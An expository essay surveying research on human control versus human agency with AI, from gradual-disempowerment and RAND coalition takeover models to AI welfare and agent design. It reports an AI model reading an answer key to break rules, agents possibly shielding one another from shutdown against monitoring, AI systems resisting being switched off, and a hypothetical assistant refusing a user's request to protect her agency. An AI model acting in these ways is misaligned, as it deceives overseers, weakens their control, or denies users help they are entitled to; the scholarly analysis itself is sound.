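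Looking ahead matters because small losses of agency can add up. If each conversation reduced a person's remaining agency by 1%, nobody would notice the loss from any single conversation, but after 200 only about 13% would be left (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Real losses may not compound like this, and practice can restore a skill. But anyone who checked only the latest conversation would miss the pattern if it existed.

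*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a more exact measure for one situation, in which the AI system does nothing except give advice. Its disempowerment index is

Dis*ₜ* = V(alone) − E[V*ₜ*].

V(alone) is how well the person could have done with no adviser. E[V*ₜ*] is how well they can expect to do at time *t* if they keep behaving as they do then. Both are based on the person's original goals. Suppose the baker could have reached 10 points alone and at first reaches 14 with advice. Her index is then −4, so the adviser has empowered her. If she comes to depend on the advice and can later expect only 7 points, the index is +3.

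In the model, as the adviser's influence over a person grows, she can secure less with a plan that ignores it, even though her goals haven't changed. Because the model holds her original goals fixed, the adviser can't improve its score by talking her into easier ones. But people often change their goals for good reasons, and few forty-year-olds would want their lives judged by what they wanted at eighteen. The paper leaves changes of goal for future work, so it addresses Mitelut and colleagues' worry that AI could reduce people's ability to pursue their goals, but not their worry that AI could change those goals.

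### Why agency needs a separate evaluation

Developers train many AI systems to maximize a reward, a number that often depends on human approval. Mitelut and colleagues argue that approval can be highest when the system has done most to shape it, so rewarding approval may not protect agency, even though people presumably disapprove of becoming helpless. They therefore want designers to separate agency from reward before optimizing the system, and to make agency an explicit aim.

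Simply adding agency to the reward would leave a problem. Imagine that one piece of advice scores 9 for approval and 3 for agency, and another scores 6 and 5. A system that adds the scores prefers the first, by 12 to 11, so enough approval can pay for a loss of agency. A system that must keep agency at 5 or above chooses the second. (Some researchers would go further and train systems to increase what people can do.)

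Mitelut and colleagues conclude that if people can't detect their own loss of agency, AI systems must increasingly evaluate that loss for them, a conclusion many supporters of human control will dislike. An assistant might then decide that the baker ought to plan her own menu, and refuse to help. She could fairly reply that she asked for help because she has two small children and no time. A system that tries to protect someone's agency by overriding their requests also takes some of it away, and people would still have to verify its evaluations. The assistant could instead give her its estimate of the loss and leave the decision to her. That is less intrusive, but she would have to weigh a loss that, by assumption, she can't detect.

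### From one user to a whole society

A baker who loses her skill can hire someone or learn again. If most people lose their skills at once, there may be nobody to hire. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that competition could spread such individual losses. People will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these human-AI teams produce work that fits human values less well but do it more cheaply, they will still win, and more of the important work will look like theirs.

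*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could end in humanity permanently losing its influence. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

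Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because somebody pays the customer to work. By their figures, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States economy, and labour had received around 60% of its output for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers. Workers will then have less to spend, so producers will have less reason to care what workers want.

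Competition pushes firms in this direction, because a company whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets its AI systems act without review. People may also stop training for careers they expect machines to take over, so human skill could decline before the machines are good enough to replace it. Workers might get no warning of this from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

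Governments also need citizens who are productive enough to tax, and soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply both the revenue and the force. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That should give some hope to a country that builds good institutions before AI revenue arrives. But oil did not replace Norwegian workers, so their government still needed them.

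The cultural argument is about which ideas survive. Ideologies that ruined the people who held them have always tended to disappear with those people, but AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove that limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the cultural argument a great point and adds that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete.

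People could lose influence in this way and still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people prosper but direct a shrinking share of what happens. They distinguish it from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. It might be acceptable to someone who cares only about living standards, but not to someone who cares about collective agency.

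### How the losses reinforce one another

Societies normally use one institution to correct another. If firms stop paying workers, the state can tax the firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help with incomes, but they think it would move the problem to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now live on what it gives them, so the government would gain leverage over them just as it came to need them less. If it also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they see and hear.

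Companies can also use their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes in their favor, as tobacco companies did for decades. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers with AI can lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, and its government may be reluctant to refuse because the company is a major source of tax revenue.

All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Every off switch might work, too, but a firm that used one would lose business to its rivals, and a government that used one would lose revenue. Human control and human agency differ most in this case, because each system can be under its owner's control while most people have no say in the combined result.

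An obvious reply is that people could own the machines, since someone with shares in AI companies doesn't need a wage. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, so this is an example of relative disempowerment at worst. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares many replies to a shell game because they keep moving the hard part. They rely on the state to solve the problem in the economy, then on voters or culture to solve it in the state.

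That complaint is fair only if all the institutions weaken at about the same time. If voters keep their power for twenty years after they lose their jobs, they have that long to protect themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. Angry voters might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene, but that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They make a good case that the incentives point the wrong way, but a weaker one that people would fail to respond in time.

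### RAND's model of who decides

If people lose influence gradually, they need a way to tell how much they have left. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, which Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote for the non-profit research institute RAND, offers one. It is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

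They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency:

- *human disenfranchisement*, where fewer humans take part in decisions;
- *AI enfranchisement*, where AI systems gain decision-making power of their own;
- *AI agenda control*, where AI systems shape which options reach the humans who decide.

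At the end of the process is a terminal state, which they define as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

In a five-member town council with majority rule, any three members can pass a motion and no two can, so each group of three is a minimal decisive coalition. There are 10 such groups, and if all five members are people, all 10 are human. Now suppose the town gives some of the seats to AI systems.

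| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold three of the five seats, but only one of the 10 possible three-member coalitions is all-human. People can still pass a measure without an AI vote, but only if all three agree. Most of the drop comes with the first AI seat, which removes six of the 10 all-human coalitions while people still hold four seats and, judging by seats alone, would seem safely in charge.

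The figure of one in 10 can also be misleading. People have less power to decide things among themselves, but each person on the council has exactly as much voting power as before, and the two AI members can't pass anything without at least one human vote.

By Moon and Boudreaux's metrics, the minimal coalitions still have three members, but their composition has changed. Replacing two people with two AI systems follows two pathways at once, since people lose seats and AI systems gain them. The town could also follow either pathway alone. If it abolished two of the five original seats, any two of the three remaining members could decide. All three minimal coalitions would be human but smaller than before, so people would be disenfranchised without any AI on the council. If the town instead kept all five people and added two AI members, a majority would need four of the seven votes. Only five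 of the 35 minimal coalitions, or one in seven, would be all-human, even though nobody would have lost a seat.

Next, the council has an AI system draw up a shortlist of plans for the town's buses. The system works through dozens of plans and puts forward three, all contracts with driverless taxi companies. The members debate and vote as usual, and nothing has changed for choices between the taxi companies. But keeping the buses now takes three members plus the shortlisting system, because a plan that isn't on the list never comes to a vote. There are still 10 minimal coalitions for such a plan, but each now consists of three council members and the shortlisting system, so every one includes an AI. The number of all-human coalitions has gone from 10 to one to none, although people still hold three seats.

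This depends on what one counts. Someone who looked only at votes on the shortlisted plans would find no effect from the shortlist, so the metrics have to cover choices that never reach a vote. It also depends on the council's rules. If any member can add a plan to the list, the three people can still save the buses. That rule works much less well for a plan that no member has heard of than for the buses, which everyone remembers. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because it would be practically invisible.

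The number of minimal coalitions measures how concentrated power is, but identifying the terminal state also requires knowing who is in them. A council of five AI systems under majority rule has 10 minimal coalitions, so by count it is far from the terminal state, even though no person has a vote. A council of five people who must all agree has exactly one minimal coalition, the whole council, so it fits the definition although no AI is involved. Moon and Boudreaux do track membership, and when Boudreaux describes the end state in the interview, he means one in which AI systems are in control.

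He gives several reasons why people might not recover from it. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Gafni (2025) supports the first reason in an extreme case, by studying groups that can vote on whether to replace their own voting rule. Gafni proves that, under certain assumptions about voters' beliefs, a dictatorship is the only rule that no vote can replace. This result applies to a terminal coalition with one member. Real dictators also fall to strikes and mutinies, which no voting rule allows for, but those work because rulers need workers and soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken that check.

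### Is agency too vague to govern by?

Human agency is already a policy goal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a RAND group including Predd, Baker and Boudreaux names "meaningful agency" for humans as a condition for benefiting from advanced AI. A sceptic will ask how a government could act on this goal, since nobody can inspect a product for meaningful agency the way they can test an off switch.

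The term "human agency" is vague partly because it has too many definitions. Chai and Railton use one broad enough to cover a robot vacuum cleaner. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) defines human agency as people's ability to hold values, set goals and make commitments, whether or not these improve their wellbeing. The last part is useful to a regulator because it separates agency from wellbeing, so a service that makes people healthier and richer could still fail to support their agency.

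Governments pursue broad goals such as public health by measuring narrower things, like infant deaths and vaccination rates. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions could serve as a similar measure for formal decisions. For the economy and culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make, or the share of widely read and watched material that people create. Some of their other suggestions are doubtful, such as treating complex legislation as a sign that people can no longer follow the law. Tax codes were too complex for most people to follow long before AI.

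A single score for agency would be much harder to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but only as shorthand. The paper notes that the number does not show how influence is distributed, and that assessing it involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. A country where ten people decide everything and one where everybody has a say could both score well on human influence. So the objection succeeds against maximizing agency as a single quantity, but not against limiting particular losses, such as a council losing the ability to put its own plans to a vote.

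### Delegation as an exercise of agency

Perhaps the baker is better off. She chose to hand over her menu, it saves her an hour a day, and telling her that she has lost agency sounds condescending. People hand decisions to doctors, lawyers and spouses all the time, and a person who refused to delegate anything would get little done.

Advocates of agency can accept nearly all of this. *Who's in Charge?* says that deferring to an AI system is neither disempowering nor a problem in itself. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. But he now writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

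Delegation can also draw people into decisions they would otherwise skip. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* makes this argument about voting. When a ballot has many proposals, voter guides may spend several dense pages on each, and few people read them all. An AI proxy that knew a voter's views could help with every proposal and might raise participation. The article concedes that this takes "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds' about trust". It also says that a voter who trusts the proxy to supply the background might not need to do any independent research, at which point the proxy has considerable influence over how the voter understands the question. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to develop AI delegates of this kind to help people keep up with faster institutions.

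Whether a person keeps their agency depends less on whether they delegate a decision than on whether they can later take it back. To do that, they must know what they handed over, still be able to do the job or find someone who can, and have an alternative. The baker meets these conditions in the first month, but she may not after ten years if no bakery in town employs anyone who can plan a menu.

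Her consent also covers only her own choices. When one firm hands its hiring to an AI system, its competitors may feel they have little choice but to do the same. Boudreaux similarly argues that each decision to delegate might make sense, but millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. Nobody agreed to that outcome, so no one can defend it as an exercise of agency.

### Votes and influence

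The most serious weakness of the RAND model is that a councillor who always votes as an AI adviser suggests still counts as a human member of a decisive coalition. The adviser may be running the town even though every council member is human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says more generally that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared.

The model includes agenda control as a form of influence beyond votes, but it has no obvious place for persuasion. Counting coalitions also treats the members as independent, which AI systems may not be. Suppose the two AI members of the council are copies of the same model and always vote together. Whenever the three people split two to one, the copies decide the result, because whichever side they join has at least three votes. If each person were equally likely to vote yes or no, the people would split in six of the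 eight possible patterns. The copies would then decide three-quarters of the votes with two of the five seats, and the table above would be the same.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. These measures would identify the obedient councillor, but they are hard to interpret. A council that overrides its AI adviser once in a hundred votes may have an excellent adviser, or may have stopped checking the advice. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting a few plainly bad recommendations and counting how many the council rejects.

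*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* measures influence more directly, by comparing what people achieve with advice to what they could have achieved without it. Nobody can run that comparison for a whole society, because there is no second society without AI. Coalition counts are easier to get, and they can show that people have lost formal power, as they certainly have in a council with no all-human coalitions left. But the counts can miss an adviser's influence, since a council that still has all 10 coalitions may be taking orders from one.

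## Objections to control as an ideal

A council that does whatever its AI adviser suggests may still be able to overrule the adviser or switch it off. In one sense the council controls the system, but many people would hesitate to say so. Some philosophers of technology think they are right to hesitate, because "control" is the wrong word for how people make decisions with machines. Others accept the word but think that certain kinds of control over AI would be wrong. Both objections would apply even if people could always switch AI systems off.

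### Decisions that people and machines make together

Control goes in one direction, from the controller to the thing controlled. But when a doctor reads a scan with the help of software, or an officer identifies an aircraft by radar, the machine also affects what the person notices and believes, and therefore what the person decides. Critics of control argue that when a machine does this in ways that neither its users nor its designers determined, humans cannot meaningfully be in control. The person and the machine produce the decision together, and nobody can trace it back to one human, although the tracing condition for meaningful human control seems to require this.

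These critics also question policymakers' usual reason for asking people to supervise machines, which is that people can reason, understand context and weigh values. The same people can also get tired, frightened or distracted. Which of these traits shape an operator's decisions depends on the situation, and automation bias and fading skills make good judgment less likely.

The alternative they offer is to define agency as impact. On this account, something is an agent if it makes a difference to what people believe, decide or do, whatever goes on inside it. Dice are agents when somebody rolls them to decide what to wear. An ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images, but not for another doctor who ignores the same images. Agency also comes in degrees, and an agent can exercise it through six channels. Imagine that a patient arrives at a hospital with stomach pain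 and a surgeon removes the appendix:

| Channel | What happens in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Goal setting | The surgeon decides that the appendix should come out |
| Sensation | A scanner and its operator produce images |
| Evaluation | Software reads the images and flags probable appendicitis |
| Action | The surgeon operates |
| Design | Engineers have chosen how sure the software must be before it flags a patient |
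| Regulation | The law and the hospital's rules say who must confirm a diagnosis |

The surgeon sets the goal, which people traditionally treat as the most important channel. But if she operates whenever the software flags a patient, its evaluation determines who has surgery, and on this account the software has more agency than she does. The engineers may have even more. If they lower the software's threshold so that it flags 90 patients in every thousand instead of 60, the surgeon will perform 30 more operations per thousand patients, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

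This is a useful way to find out where a decision came from, but it doesn't show that decisions are untraceable. Someone who knows that the new threshold produced 30 operations has traced them. The account also rejects the idea, common among similar theories, that agency belongs only to the whole combination of people and machines. Courts need individuals they can hold liable, and a combination has no natural boundary, since the radar and its operator belong to a unit, the unit to an army, and the army to an alliance. So the account recognizes agents at every level, including single people. The tracing condition requires only a responsible person who understands the system, so a decision doesn't have to come from one mind. The objection works better against the cruder assumption that whoever signs a decision must be its source.

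If agency is defined as impact, a technician whose ideas everyone ignores has little or no agency in her company, however clear her aims are. That describes her influence accurately, but it would be a terrible basis for her rights, and the account leaves human rights to theories based on people's capacities. "Influence" is a less confusing word for what the six channels carry.

### Governed mutualism

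If people and machines shape each other's decisions, perhaps the aim should be a good relationship between them. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes replacing obedience with "conditional mutualism under governance". Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to obey people unless this would harm someone, suit one machine with one master. A model used simultaneously in schools, hospitals and warehouses receives conflicting instructions, and obeying an incomplete instruction literally can do damage.

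In ecology, mutualism is a relationship in which two species benefit each other. It tends to last only while both gain and neither can exploit the other for long. In Chakraborty's version, people supply AI systems with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and get back prediction, memory and physical help. Institutions keep the exchange fair. The aim is to maximize

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC,

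where S stands for safety, U for usefulness to both sides, R for reversibility, D for the bounded development of AI, and C for the risk of conflict. The Greek letters are weights.

In Chakraborty's simulations, governed mutualism scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence. Without governance, the score fell to 0.320 and AI came to dominate. Very heavy governance prevented domination but scored only 0.352, because it suppressed useful development and still left some conflict. Success also depended on the starting point. Of the combinations Chakraborty tried, 40.5% ended in domination by AI and another 7% got stuck with little benefit. These figures come from equations rather than measurements of real societies, and Chakraborty presents them as tests of the model's consistency. The formula also counts the development of AI as good in itself, so a reader who gives that development no weight will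 judge strict governance less harshly.

The proposal no longer measures success by obedience, but it departs from human control less than its name suggests. People keep authority over goals, high-impact exceptions and the decision to escalate a problem, and AI systems are supposed to prefer actions that people can pause or undo. For example, an AI system could run a warehouse's logistics but not change the warehouse's purpose.

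It is also unclear what the AI side gains. An AI system's dependence on electricity does not show that it benefits from receiving it, since a fridge depends on electricity too. Unless AI systems have interests of their own, all the benefits go to people, and the relationship is a service rather than mutualism. Chakraborty leaves the moral status of AI open.

### AI as a tool that somebody owns

In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School rejects all talk of partnership with AI. She describes three views of AI, as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and defends the third. She argues that collaborators need a similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility, and that current AI systems lack these capacities. In her view, people who speak of "conjoined agency" therefore confuse the working of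 an algorithm with the action of a person. She holds that an agent must have forethought and intentions, and be able to regulate and reflect on what it does.

Margaryan also objects to describing AI as a rival that could take power from humanity. She says this makes agency seem to pass to the machines, when it really passes to the people who design and control them. The same point applies to talk of collaboration, though she doesn't make it there. If a hospital announces that its surgeon and its software "decided together", a patient may not think to ask which company set the threshold for recommending surgery, or whether that company earns more when surgeons operate more often.

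The software still influences the surgeon who follows every flag, even if it is called a tool, and Margaryan herself warns against depending on tools and the logic built into them. Her list of what machines lack also fits some systems better than others. AI agents that plan a long task, check their results and change course have something like forethought, although that falls far short of moral responsibility. Much of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Both sides want people to consider who designed the machine, and neither gives a reason to take away the surgeon's power to overrule it.

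How much of the objection remains depends on how much control one asks for. Complete control over a decision would mean that the machine contributed nothing the person had not specified. That would make the software pointless, because the surgeon uses it to learn something she doesn't already know. She doesn't have that kind of control over her colleagues or textbooks either. She can still have considerable control, because she can look at the images herself, ask for a second opinion and reject the flag, and the hospital can withdraw the software if it is often wrong. This is compatible with a joint decision until she can no longer form a view of her own, since she would then never have a reason to reject the flag, even though she could.

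### Control over something that looks like a person

Nyholm accepts that control over AI usually makes people safer, but points out that people also value or condemn control for its own sake, depending on who is controlling what. Many philosophers treat self-control as part of virtue or human dignity, and audiences admire a violinist's command of the instrument. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery the extreme case. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over AI is clearly good and when something is wrong with wanting it.

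He suggests that control is clearly good when it amounts to self-control. A hospital that uses software to pursue its goals is acting partly through the software, so controlling the software is a way for the hospital to control itself. Losing control of the software would be a little like getting drunk and then losing control of a car.

Humanlike robots are the difficult case for the ideal of control. When Elon Musk presented plans for the Tesla Bot in 2021, he promised that it would be friendly, slow enough to run away from and weak enough to overpower. The same promises would sound more sinister about Erica, a robot that looks like a real woman, than about the faceless Tesla Bot. Nyholm thinks that complete control over Erica would represent something deeply wrong, one person's control over another. He does not claim that Erica herself would be a victim, because he is sceptical that robots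 will ever have humanlike minds. Giving up control could also be dangerous, so he would prefer designers to avoid the dilemma by making robots humanlike only when they have a strong reason. Therapy might be one such reason, as with Kaspar, a robot that therapists have tried with autistic children.

A published reply to Nyholm denies that something is wrong merely because it represents control over a person, since such control is often fine. Parents, teachers, employers and leaders of research teams all have considerable control over other people, and would do their jobs badly without it. No one really wants complete control, either. Even a jealous partner doesn't want to decide how much cereal the other person eats. Control is acceptable when it stays within its proper role. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in the classroom but may not choose the pupil's friends. The owner of an emotional-support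 robot may likewise make sure it is safe and therapeutic, but probably shouldn't force it to utter slurs.

The reply seems right about representation. A puppeteer has complete control over a humanlike figure, and audiences don't object. The comparison with employers is less reassuring, because no employer may switch off an employee, read her thoughts or rewrite her goals, and these are the powers that advocates of control most want over AI. Using them on a robot that merely looks like a person is at worst in poor taste, but if a robot has interests of its own, the comparison doesn't justify the powers that safety requires.

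### Willing servants

One possible solution is to build AI systems that like being under control. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AI systems that are roughly as intelligent as people and have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. They want only to serve humans, and serving makes them happy. They never have to do anything immoral, they could leave at any time, and they have wanted to serve from the beginning rather than being brainwashed into it. Bales argues that creating such servants would still impair their autonomy, which gives people a strong moral reason not to do it, though other reasons could outweigh it.

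His argument assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others and partly on where the person's desires came from. He supports the second point with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, so the dean hypnotizes Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two women now want the same things, but Beth seems to have lost some of her autonomy.

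One objection to a willing servant is that all its desires come from somebody else. It wants to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect even though she has some wishes of her own, which the servant does not.

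The servant's desires also have a bad origin. Everybody's desires have outside causes, so Bales has to explain why these causes are worse than genes or parents. On Mele's account, a desire is forced on someone if they receive it at their creation and cannot shed it. People may be born with a few desires like that, such as those for food and warmth, but they acquire many others, while all of the servant's desires are of this kind. Bales prefers a different explanation, that an outside influence impairs autonomy when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency, as when a maker designs another mind to want only what the maker wishes.

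Petersen defends the opposite view in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), arguing that designing robots to want to serve could be permissible. Bales discusses Petersen's comparison with labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching things. Few people think this was wrong, but Bales answers that labradors have plenty of other desires and often want to keep fetching after their owners have had enough.

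Another objection is that the servant loses nothing, because people might not have made it at all except as a servant. Bales replies with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. This is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. But most people imagine the child suffering, and the AI servant is happy, so the example may be persuasive partly because of misery that the servant doesn't feel. Bales could instead point to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which he opens with. Conditioning makes the novel's lower castes fit for their work, and many readers are appalled anyway.

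Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, is less worried. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports his view that creating AI systems that want to serve is probably acceptable but deserves serious scrutiny. Long asks in the interview how people could end up sharing the world with a large population of AI systems that hate their work, and why nobody would have improved matters. He expects people to understand such minds much better by then. His argument gives some hope that AI workers would not be miserable. It does not answer Bales's point about autonomy, because the servants Bales describes are not miserable either.

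That point creates a difficulty for Russell's approach to safe AI. If a machine that pursues only people's objectives had moral status, it would be very close to Bales's willing servant. Bales leaves room for compromise. On Mele's account, an AI system might serve people to some extent and keep its autonomy if it also had a range of other desires, many of which it could shed or had developed for itself. But those desires might give it a reason to resist being switched off. Pursuing only people's objectives would then make the system safe but also make it wrong to create.

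### If AI has no moral status, or nobody can tell

Bales concludes that, other things being equal, people should make sure that an AI system either lacks moral status or is not a willing servant. If AI systems have no moral status, his argument gives no reason to limit control over them. People would not wrong such systems by choosing their goals, monitoring them constantly or deleting them. The remaining reasons for restraint would concern humans, such as what the control represents or how it affects the people who exercise it.

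There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is conscious or has wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some present AI systems have wellbeing, and that it would be reasonable to be at least 10% confident that they do. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% for 2050. It also notes that some American states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI. Such a ban limits what courts may do without settling whether any AI system is being harmed.

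A 10% chance that a model matters morally is awkward to act on. If a company runs a million copies of it, either all the copies matter or none do, so the company is taking a 10% risk of wronging a million beings at once, rather than wronging 100,000 for certain. Some philosophers would refuse to reason this way. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) criticizes the growing movement for AI welfare and argues that care should go to living beings before AI. That priority is sensible when the two compete for money or attention, but less helpful when kindness to an AI system would take almost none of either.

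### Do AI safety and AI welfare conflict?

Bradley and Saad (2025) make the clearest case that they do conflict, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine that in 2080 a company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Because the law requires safety testing, the company confines her, watches her and changes her goals. These are standard ways to align an AI system, but doing any of them to a human would be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad describe ten such ethical challenges, which arise from ordinary judgements about wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning AI systems that merit moral consideration, and that developers should wait until they have resolved these problems. They neither recommend creating such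 systems without aligning them nor claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

Emma is an easy case because she has a brain very like a human's. For language models, the conflict has the same form but depends on much less certain claims about welfare. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting the behaviour of near-future AI systems and training them with rewards (reinforcement learning) could both harm them, and that avoiding these harms partly conflicts with safety. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) finds that the conditions in which a rational agent flourishes seem to conflict with standard approaches to reducing existential risk, which put an AI system's goals, resources and sense of its own worth under human control.

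AI agents' concern for each other's welfare could also weaken human control. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that considers shutdown harmful may want to shield other agents from it. This matters because developers often use one model to check another. The paper adds that nobody has yet established a link between such concern and collusion in current models.

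Other researchers think the conflict between protecting humans and protecting AI systems is overstated. *Understand, align, cooperate* grants that there are genuine tensions but calls the choice a false one, because many of the best measures protect both. The research organisation Eleos AI deliberately looks for such measures, and its *Research priorities for AI welfare* mentions ways of communicating and cooperating with AI systems. Experts who commented in the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) disagreed with one another. One thought the two concerns were likely to conflict. Another suggested giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which might make humans safer and AI systems better off. Even if such rights served both safety and welfare, they would reduce human control.

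Some experimental evidence suggests that the goals can coincide. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies states that resemble good or bad welfare in their effects on behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. When the researchers repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the model showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often; for instance, it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Training it on its own narrated solutions reduced both. The results are preliminary and come from one model, but they give developers a reason to avoid such states even if they are certain that no AI system has moral status.

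They don't resolve Bales's objection. Training that makes a model seem less frustrated may improve its condition or may only stop it from showing frustration. If the model has moral status, adjusting its mind until it no longer objects to its treatment is close to creating a willing servant.

The conflict is probably more serious for some kinds of control than for others. Stopping a system need not destroy it, because a developer can store its weights and memory and restart it later. Monitoring is intrusive, but people accept a lot of it in dangerous jobs. Changing a system's goals is harder to justify, but it is also the kind of control people need most when those goals turn out to be bad.

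If some AI systems have moral status, quarantine may be a better model for controlling them than employment. A health authority may confine someone who has done nothing wrong because the disease is dangerous, but it must keep the restrictions as light as it can and lift them once the danger has passed. Under this model, people could keep control of an AI system for as long as they could not verify its aims, but the benefit of cheap, obedient labour would not be enough to justify control.

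## How the two goals change the design of AI systems

Human control and human agency call for many of the same design features, so the differences are easiest to see in a single product. A hypothetical example is an AI agent that manages the work and finances of a self-employed piano tuner. It answers her customers, plans her week, sends invoices, pays bills, prepares her tax return and moves spare money into savings.

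### One agent, designed twice

A designer who cares only about human control would give the tuner permissions, approval steps, logs and a stop function. Permissions limit what the agent can do, so it can spend from her business account but cannot borrow in her name. Approval steps make it get her consent before certain actions, such as payments above $200. Logs record what it has done. The stop function halts it, and a careful designer decides in advance what happens to a half-finished bank transfer.

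A designer who also cares about the user's agency would keep all of this and add to it. The agent would explain her options when she has a real choice, and help her keep the skills she would need without it. It would ask before making choices that could change her life, even if they cost nothing. It would also let her stop using it and take her records with her.

| Situation | Designed for control | Designed for agency as well |
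|---|---|---|
| A $900 tax bill is due | The agent waits for her approval | It also shows how it reached the figure |
| A concert hall offers regular Saturday work | It accepts, because no payment is involved | It asks first, and mentions that she teaches on Saturdays |
| She needs new prices for next year | It sets them within a range she has allowed | She drafts them herself, and it comments afterwards |
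| She wants to quit the service | She stops the agent and withdraws its access | She also takes her accounts, customer list and notes on each piano |

The $200 rule makes the agent ask about a tax bill that she owes anyway, but lets it give up her Saturdays without asking. Designers can easily set limits on money, but they can't know what matters to her unless she tells them or the agent finds out. The last row affects control too, because she can't realistically stop the agent if that means losing eight years of customer records.

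The extra features take up her time, and some will annoy her. A tuner who hates pricing may not want to practise it, so she should be able to turn that feature off.

Having an agent ask for approval before every action isn't a solution. If it takes 60 actions a day and its user spends 20 seconds on each, the user loses 20 minutes a day to pressing "yes". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reducing supervision moves the work of checking rather than removing it. Somebody has to set the limits beforehand and check the results afterwards. The paper recommends concentrating people's attention before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects someone other than the person who delegated it.

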